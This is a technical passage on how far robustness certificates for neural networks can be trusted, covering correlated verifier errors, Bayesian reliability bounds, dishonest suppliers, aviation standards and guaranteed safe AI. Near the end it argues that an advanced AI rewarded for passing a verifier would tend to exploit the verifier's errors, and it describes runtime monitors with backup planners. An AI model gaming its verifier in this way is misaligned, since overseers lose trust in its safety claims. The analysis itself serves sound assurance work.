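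Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, which still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused over half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

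Littlewood and Rushby describe a model that explains why separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is

p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure on a particular input. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose two verifiers each return a false "holds" on half of the hardest 2% of non-robust instances and never on the rest. Each has an error rate of 1%, so independence would predict that both are wrong on 0.01% of the instances. They are actually both wrong on 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

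The next table uses the first example, in which 1 certificate in 1,050 was false, and adds a hypothetical second verifier. The second verifier has the same error rate as the first and certifies every robust instance that the first does. Some errors have a cause that both verifiers share, and in those cases the second always repeats the first's mistake.

| Share of the first tool's errors with a shared cause | Share of joint certificates that are false |
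|---|---|
| none | 1 in 73,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,100 |
| all | 1 in 1,050 |

If two tools share a tenth of their errors, most of the benefit of using both is lost. For average pooling, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT belonged in the last row, because both computed their bounds with the same faulty library. A user should therefore compare the tools' libraries, solvers and file readers before counting their answers as separate evidence. An interval-based CPU tool with outward rounding and a GPU tool based on linear bounds probably share fewer faults than two tools built on auto_LiRPA, though both could still misread the same specification.

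Coding agents have made it easy to write a second verifier, as vibecheck shows. But Ron and colleagues' results suggest that two verifiers written this way may share some mistakes even if their developers use different models.

### Possible perfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two subsystems can shut the reactor down. The primary subsystem has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

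They call such a component "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in the critical way, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex component A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple component B is imperfect. Then:

probability that the system fails on a random demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both components fail, which requires B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Knowing that A has failed on a hard demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

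Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and a single doubt can affect both. If A fails in a test, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less credible. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate probability C, for a fault common to both components, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes:

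C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

They consider C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C. They give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although it had plenty of fuel elsewhere. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier was in control, but it couldn't send commands to the pumps. The warning system ignored a separate low-fuel alarm because it accepted that alarm only if both computers had failed. Both protections failed because they relied on the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer.

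The formula also applies when a small checker checks the verifier's proofs. The verifier is A, with f replacing P_A, and the checker is B. Suppose f is 1.44%, the chance that the checker has any fault is 1%, and C, which covers problems such as a misread specification, is 0.1%. The combined rate of false certificates on non-robust instances is at most 0.114%. With the earlier values of r and t, and a checker that accepts every correct proof, about 1 certificate in 13,300 would be false. A faultless checker would improve this only to 1 in 15,200, so checking the specification would achieve much more than further work on the checker.

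The assessor must define perfection in terms of what the user needs. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a program proved correct may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. The proof of Tobler and colleagues' certifier, for example, doesn't cover networks that round their arithmetic. A user who needs certificates for every deployed network therefore has to set the certifier's probability of imperfection to 1, and the formula then gives no benefit.

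It is also unclear where a value such as 1% should come from. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ for thoroughly analysed software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions about its failures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) return to the other weak point, the dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two components.

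One alternative to C is to work with confidence levels, an approach that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This requires no assumption about how the two beliefs are related, but it leaves a 15% doubt and sets no limit on the failure probability if that doubt is justified.

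Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical methods can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at that level. The number of test cases needed supports their argument. Showing with 95% confidence that f is below one in a million would take about three million planted counterexamples, with no false "holds" on any of them. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Even that would take about 30,000 cases, nearly 150 times as many as SoundnessBench has.

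### What a clean record can support

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean test record with the possibility that a program has no faults. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only for the beliefs that the evidence supports. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the least favourable result.

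Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the verifier has probability θ of never returning a false "holds". After k planted cases without an error, the probability of an error on the next one is at most the largest value, over all y between 0 and 1, of

(1 − θ)·y·(1 − y)ᵏ / (θ + (1 − θ)·(1 − y)ᵏ)

Here y is the error rate that the verifier would have if it were faulty. A high y would probably have caused an error during the test, and a very low y would rarely cause one later, so the worst value lies in between. For 206 clean cases, the results are as follows, again with r = 5% and t = 80%:

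| Belief that the verifier has no such fault (θ) | Largest error rate on non-robust instances | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 50% | 0.13% | 1 in 11,300 |
| 90% | 0.019% | 1 in 80,000 |

All three results are better than 1 in 1,050 with the same test record. The improvement comes partly from the initial belief and partly from using an average error rate instead of a 95% upper bound. If θ is 0, the formula gives no useful limit, because a clean record can't exclude every unfavourable prior.

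Salako and Muhammad's results also apply to longer periods. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults and it then passes k tests, the chance that it passes k more is at least 97.4%, whatever k is. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor has to find the worst prior again for each different prediction.

Few of today's verifiers could justify even the 10% in the first row. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all ignore rounding, so each would return a false "holds" for some network. An assessor could exclude such networks by considering only ordinarily trained ones at the usual radii, but would then need evidence that the user's network is one of these. A small certifier that accounts for rounding is a much better candidate.

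The formula also assumes that test results are independent, which clustered bugs violate. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when the calculation allows for correlated tests, conservative confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit at first grows with each success but eventually falls towards zero. A long run of successes is also what one would expect if the tests were so strongly correlated that each new one added almost no information.

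Confidence doesn't decline in this way if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults, and which must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system meets this limit keeps rising, but towards a ceiling below certainty, because the tests can't rule out a faulty system that would give the same result on every test. A verifier with a bug in how it handles a layer that the benchmark never uses is an example of such a system.

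Verifiers also change from year to year, and a new version may contain new bugs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have extended conservative Bayesian methods to self-driving car software that receives updates. One method carries confidence over from the old version by assuming the update was an improvement. For a verifier, the developers would have to justify this assumption separately for each kind of layer they changed.

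### Certificates compared with attacks

The same calculation can compare a certificate with a failed attack. Suppose 30% of instances are not robust, and a strong attack finds a counterexample for 88% of those. If the attack fails on an instance, the probability that the instance is not robust drops from 30% to 4.9%, which is roughly the 5% in the first example. With f = 1.44% and t = 80%, the results are:

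| Evidence | Probability that the instance is not robust |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| failed attack | 1 in 20 |
| certificate | 1 in 130 |
| failed attack and certificate | 1 in 1,080 |

The attack makes the certificate about eight times as reliable, provided f is the same whether or not an attack has failed. That assumption is doubtful for rounding errors, which produce a false certificate when the smallest margin is barely below zero. Counterexamples with such small violations are also hard for an attack to find. The attack is a better safeguard against a bug that greatly raises bounds, because the verifier may certify networks with large, obvious failures.

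A failed attack also covers some things that a certificate leaves out, provided the tester attacks the deployed program rather than the verifier's copy of the network. Attacking the deployed program tests the network with its actual rounding, libraries and hardware, so it can reveal a mistake in the file that the verifier read.

A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack if f/t is below the attack's miss rate. In the example, f/t is 1.8% and the miss rate is 12%. For the 2023 version of Marabou on vision transformers, f/t was 95%, so even a mediocre attack's failure would have been stronger evidence. Miss rates vary just as widely, and the miss rate was 79% on SoundnessBench's networks, which were trained to defeat attacks.

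Using a verifier as well as an attack also shows which instances need more attention. In the first example, an instance that survives the attack but gets "unknown" from the verifier has about a 1 in 5 chance of not being robust, compared with 1 in 20 when only the attack result is known. Someone who only ran attacks would treat such an instance the same as the certified ones.

The comparison favours certificates more when the attacker may be better than the tester. A 12% miss rate applies only to today's attack, and next year's may easily find some of the counterexamples it misses. If a certificate is true, no attack on that region can ever succeed. An imperfect certificate is therefore better evidence than testing alone when tests with known answers cover the network's layers, the radius is large compared with the rounding error, and the network comes from someone with no reason to deceive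 the verifier.

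## What someone relying on a certificate should require

A buyer, regulator or safety engineer usually sees only the result of a verifier that someone else ran. If that result is a line in a brochure such as "certified robust at ε = 0.02", nobody can repeat the check, because the line doesn't identify the network, the images, the tool or the arithmetic. The claim can't be refuted either, since a counterexample refutes only a claim about a particular network and region.

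### What a certificate must state

The table contains two usable certificates with invented details. One comes from bound propagation for a classifier of handwritten digits, and the other from randomised smoothing for a classifier of small colour photographs.

| Item | Bound propagation | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Network | digits.onnx, with the file's hash | photos.onnx, with the file's hash, plus normal noise with σ = 0.5 |
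| Property | "7" scores higher than every other digit, and a tie is a failure | "cat" is the smoothed classifier's most likely class |
| Region | test image 1,204, where each pixel may change by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 | test image 87, up to a straight-line distance of 1.13 on the same scale |
| Form of soundness | sound if both the tool and the network use exact arithmetic | the chance that the noise leads to a false certificate is at most 10⁻⁷ |
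| Evidence | lower bound of 0.37 on the margin | 99,000 of 100,000 votes for "cat" |
| Deployed network | float32, a named version of ONNX Runtime, a named processor | float32, a named GPU, a vote over 1,000 noisy copies that may abstain |
| Tool | alpha-beta-CROWN, with its exact version and settings file | exact version of the smoothing code, which draws noise in whole brightness levels |
| Randomness and attempts | no randomness in the bound; one earlier run, at 0.03, returned "unknown" | one run, with noise drawn after the supplier fixed the network; σ chosen on other images |
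| Proof | list of case splits, which a separate program checked using Gurobi | none, but the buyer can repeat the vote |
| Other results | 1,000 random test images: 870 "holds", 21 "violated", 109 "unknown" | all 10,000 test images, including every abstention |

A hash of the weights file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does, ties the certificate to one set of trained weights. Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that the design of a machine-learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns. Retraining with the same design can produce a network with different counterexamples, so the retrained network needs a new certificate.

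The hash should also cover any code that prepares the image. Suppose the program divides each pixel value by 0.25 before passing it to the network. A change of 0.02 at the network's input then corresponds to a change of only 0.005 in the photograph, so a supplier who reports 0.02 overstates the region's radius by a factor of four.

A certificate that states the lower bound on the margin is much more useful than one that states only "holds". The tool in the first certificate ignores rounding, but its lower bound is above 0.01, so a reader can still accept it for the deployed network if they can prove that rounding in the tool and the network shifts the margin by at most 0.01 in total. If the lower bound were 10⁻⁹, the same reader would have to reject the certificate. In the smoothing certificate, the vote count lets a reader recompute the radius without access to the network.

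Earlier attempts matter even when the tool isn't random. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN's average-pooling bug produced more false certificates with one branching method than with the other. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the first "holds" result is more likely to pick up such an error than someone who fixed the settings in advance.

If a certificate leaves out an item, the reader should assume the least favourable answer. They should treat a tool with no stated form of soundness as a heuristic verifier. A smoothing result with no stated number of attempts could be a lucky one picked from a thousand.

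### Honest and dishonest suppliers

If a supplier is honest, any false certificate is an accident. The supplier trained the network to do a job, ran a standard tool, and would rather know about a mistake. Estimates of how often the verifier errs are relevant in this case, as long as they come from test cases that resemble the supplier's network.

A dishonest supplier gains from a false certificate and can search for one. Suppose a verifier wrongly certifies a random 1% of non-robust networks. A supplier who trains 200 non-robust networks and runs the verifier on each has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of getting at least one false certificate. The buyer sees only one network with a "holds" verdict, so the 1% average error rate does not measure the buyer's risk. The supplier can also raise the chance of a false certificate by choosing among several verifiers.

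The forms of soundness differ in what such a supplier can do with them:

| Form of soundness | What a dishonest supplier can do | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under stated assumptions | build a network that violates an assumption, such as exact arithmetic | check the assumption or use a tool that doesn't need it |
| Up to a tolerance | shrink all the scores until every violation is within the tolerance | subtract the tolerance from the margin before verification |
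| With a stated probability | repeat the run until the noise is favourable | draw the noise after the supplier has fixed the network, and run once |
| For most inputs | put the failures in a tiny part of the region | nothing, because the guarantee permits this |
| Heuristic | search for a network that the tool gets wrong | demand a proof or use a sound tool |

Rerunning the verifier exposes a fabricated result. It also exposes a smoothing result that passed by chance, because a false radius survives a second run with new noise with probability at most α. But rerunning a deterministic tool only repeats its mistakes. A proof that a separate program can check is better protection, because its validity doesn't depend on who produced it or why.

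The supplier should publish the hash of the network before the buyer chooses the test images and draws the noise. A supplier who knows the images in advance can train a network to pass on those images alone.

The deployment environment is harder to protect, because the supplier usually knows it. Szász and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough information about the environment can hide harmful behaviour from the verifier. Attacking the verifier's copy of the network won't reveal this behaviour, because it appears only in deployment. The buyer has to test the network where it will run, and the verifier has to account for that environment's arithmetic.

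A hash is of little use if the supplier keeps the weights secret or runs the network on its own servers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the data behind it, offer a partial solution. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) use them in *FairProof* to certify fairness, meaning that a network's decision about a person doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. Their certification method is closely related to robustness certification. The supplier publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that the certificate belongs to the committed network. The method handles fully connected ReLU networks, which are much simpler than most networks in commercial use.

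A zero-knowledge proof of certification shows that the supplier ran a given procedure correctly on the committed weights. If the procedure ignores rounding, the certificate still has that gap. These proof systems also normally calculate with whole numbers, so they cover a rounded version of the network. A supplier who deploys the float32 original is deploying a different network. For smoothing, the proof would also have to show that the supplier didn't choose the noise.

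### Aviation: sound methods and qualified tools

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when to accept evidence from a software tool. DO-178C is the main guidance for software on commercial aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) is the European edition of DO-333. *Relation to safety standards*, a guide from the tool vendor AbsInt, quotes the supplement's definition of a sound method as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

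*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes draft guidance that its authors were helping to write. The draft required applicants to justify the soundness of each method, and to describe and justify every assumption, including those about the target computer and the range of the data. It also kept testing mandatory. Applicants who analysed source code had to show that the proven properties still held for the compiled program. For a neural network, the corresponding step would be to show that a property proven for the mathematical network still holds for the deployed one.

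A verifier that is sound under stated assumptions fits this definition once the applicant has justified the assumptions. A verifier with a tolerance can also fit if the applicant claims only the weaker property it proves, and argues separately that this property is good enough. Weakening the claim doesn't make randomised smoothing fit, because an unlucky random sample can still produce a false certificate, and the definition doesn't allow even a small probability of error.

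The larger gap is that DO-333 requires the underlying method to be sound, but not the tool, as Cofer (2015) stresses in the conference slides *Are You Qualified For This Position?* The typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers, so a published proof in exact arithmetic could satisfy this requirement even if the program ignores rounding or mishandles average pooling. Catching such faults is left to the justification of assumptions and to DO-330, the guidance on qualifying tools.

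DO-330 has five qualification levels, and a tool's level depends on what it does. A compiler faces the strictest rules because it could insert an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a neural network verifier could only fail to detect one. If engineers use the verifier's answer only for the check it automates, the verifier needs the lowest level, TQL-5, even for software whose failure would be catastrophic. If they also use the answer to justify skipping other checks, it needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

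According to Cofer, a tool at tool qualification levels (TQL) 1 to 4 must meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. But at TQL-5, the expected evidence is test cases showing that the tool meets its stated requirements. A test suite without overlapping pooling windows would have missed the bug in auto_LiRPA. An applicant who wants more protection could list "the bounds include float32 rounding" among the tool's requirements and test for it.

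Qualifying a small proof checker instead of the verifier can provide stronger evidence for less work. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated this for model checkers, which explore all the possible behaviours of a design. A related case study, *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues), found the approach feasible for the model checker Kind 2. Cofer also considers comparing the answers of two independent tools, but thinks at least one would probably still need qualification.

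Experience with any of this is limited. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that such tools had rarely been qualified, and a seminar description from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, says that most practising engineers don't understand soundness well. A regulator who asks only whether a tool is "qualified" may be truthfully told that it is, yet learn little about whether it issues false certificates.

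### Rules for neural networks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for machine learning and already applies its concept papers on the subject to certification projects through special conditions. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist or work alongside people, includes a table of what an applicant must redo after a change. If only the platform that runs the network changes, most objectives for the training process need no new work, but the objectives for implementing the network on the platform apply again. Certificates should be divided the same way, because a proof about the trained network over the real numbers still holds after a change of hardware, while a claim about the deployed network may not.

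Some aviation domains have no guidance on software assurance. For networks that stand in for physical simulations in those domains, the same EASA paper leaves the link to DO-330, the tool qualification standard, to a later issue.

In April 2023, EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project on formal methods for machine learning. They tried formal and statistical methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use in maintenance on the ground. The EASA summary concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that the tools need to handle larger networks. It doesn't recommend specific tools, distinguish between tools that account for rounding and tools that don't, or give an acceptable error rate.

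Cofer's 2023 slides, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, present a toolbox that includes alpha-beta-CROWN, NNV and Marabou. All three ignore rounding, and a "holds" from NNV may come from its sampling mode. Cofer thought that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be certified first, even for critical uses, but that complex networks, such as those that process images, couldn't yet meet the objectives. For the simple networks, he would accept extremely dense testing instead of formal methods. As with the 5 × 5 grid, such testing would prove a property only if combined with a limit on how fast the output can change.

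His outline of AS6983, a standard that an industry committee was drafting, also uses different vocabulary. "Stability" means that small disturbances around the training data don't cause large changes in the output, which is close to what a robustness certificate covers. "Robustness" means behaviour near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. A supplier could therefore mistakenly present a robustness certificate as evidence for the wrong objective.

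Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its public summary describes guidance on selecting, applying and managing these methods, but doesn't mention tolerances, error probabilities or rounding. A supplier that says it followed the standard therefore still needs to state the form of soundness.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no radius or error rate and doesn't require formal verification, so a supplier could offer a proof, a smoothing certificate or a set of failed attacks as evidence. It also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The duties for high-risk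 systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

EASA is turning this part of the Act into aviation rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. These texts would be a natural place to require applicants to state which form of soundness they claim.

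### True certificates about the wrong property

A certificate can be true, with a checked proof, and still not address the buyer's concern. Cofer's 2023 slides give an example from a Boeing network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Using Marabou, engineers found that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but doesn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A supplier who published only the first result would have issued a true certificate for a network with a dangerous fault.

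Brown and colleagues' account of DO-333 covers part of this problem. Reviewers must confirm that the formal statement is a conservative version of the original requirement, and applicants should show that the set of requirements is complete, with an output specified for every input condition. Both tasks are much harder for a network that recognises objects, because nobody can formally define "pedestrian".

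Robustness certificates avoid the difficulty by covering only small changes to an image whose label is known. These changes may be very different from those that occur in use. If a camera's movement shifts the image by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white digit can go from 0 to 1, which is 50 times the change that the bound-propagation certificate covers. The smoothing certificate covers changes up to a straight-line distance of 1.13, so one colour value can go from 0 to 1, but two cannot, because the distance would then be √2, or about 1.41. Neither certificate covers a small sticker on the object.

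The choice of test images can also mislead. A supplier whose network is certified on 40% of a collection of 10,000 images can pick 100 that pass and report a rate of 100%. If the buyer instead draws 300 images at random from the collection and all pass, the buyer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the collection would fail. The result applies to new images only if they resemble those in the collection.

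People may also disagree about the correct label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that alpha-beta-CROWN had found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One was an altered 0 that the network labelled 6, and it did look like a 6. To judge thousands of such images, they used a panel of other networks and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. By this standard, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were not real mistakes.

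When the researchers checked one network from each collection by hand, the shares were higher: 79 of 695 on MNIST and 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10. The paper gives the MNIST rate as 12.86%, but 79 of 695 is 11.4%.

Disputed labels affect certificates too. If the region around a 0 contains an image that most people would read as a 6, a certificate guarantees that the network calls that image a 0. Afzal and colleagues tried a more lenient property that lets the network give any label the panel accepts for the original image. With the same networks and regions, the number of MNIST certificates rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The lenient property suits someone who doesn't mind whether an ambiguous digit is read as a 1 or a 7, but it would be a poor choice for a bank that reads the amounts on cheques.

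### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend certificates from small regions around images to the behaviour of advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

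"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks versions of each component of its framework by strength, and it allows the verifier to provide a bound on the probability of harm instead of a full proof. It argues that tests alone can't rule out failures in situations nobody tried, while a quantitative guarantee gives a regulator something to compare with an acceptable level of risk. It also argues that people could audit the proof without understanding how the AI works.

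Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, not about the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions such a model would need. For example, proving that an AI's advice on biology can't help anyone cause an epidemic would require predicting how new organisms behave in human bodies.

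Proponents can reply that a world model needn't be exact, because it can include its own uncertainty and the proof can cover every possibility the model leaves open. This is the same idea as rounding outward, and it has the same drawback. If the model leaves too many possibilities open, the verifier can't prove that anything useful is safe.

Dickson's argument is stronger when the world model is doubtful. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁹ if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong. The overall bound on the probability of harm is then just over 1%, and a better verifier would hardly change it. For a collision-avoidance system, engineers know the equations of motion and the limits of the aircraft, so the model could be far less doubtful and the quality of the verifier would matter more.

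An advanced AI may also behave like the dishonest supplier. If it designs systems or writes plans that must pass a verifier, and training rewards it for passing, it will tend to find the verifier's errors even if it doesn't intend to deceive. A guarantee for most inputs, or a heuristic verifier's good record, would then provide almost no assurance. A tolerance with a proven limit would still hold. So would a stated probability, if the random draws came after the AI had committed to its answer and it had only one attempt. In principle, graded guarantees can therefore support safety claims about advanced AI, but only if they hold against a deliberate search for errors and concern properties that someone can write down.

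Scale is another obstacle. The largest network in the APTP proof experiments had 1.7 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Engineers may be able to avoid verifying a large network by checking each of its proposed actions with a simpler program. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a monitor predicted where the neural network's plan would take the aircraft and could switch to a conventional backup planner. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. With this design, the safety claim depends on the monitor, the backup planner and the predicted paths of both aircraft, which are all far easier to examine than the network.
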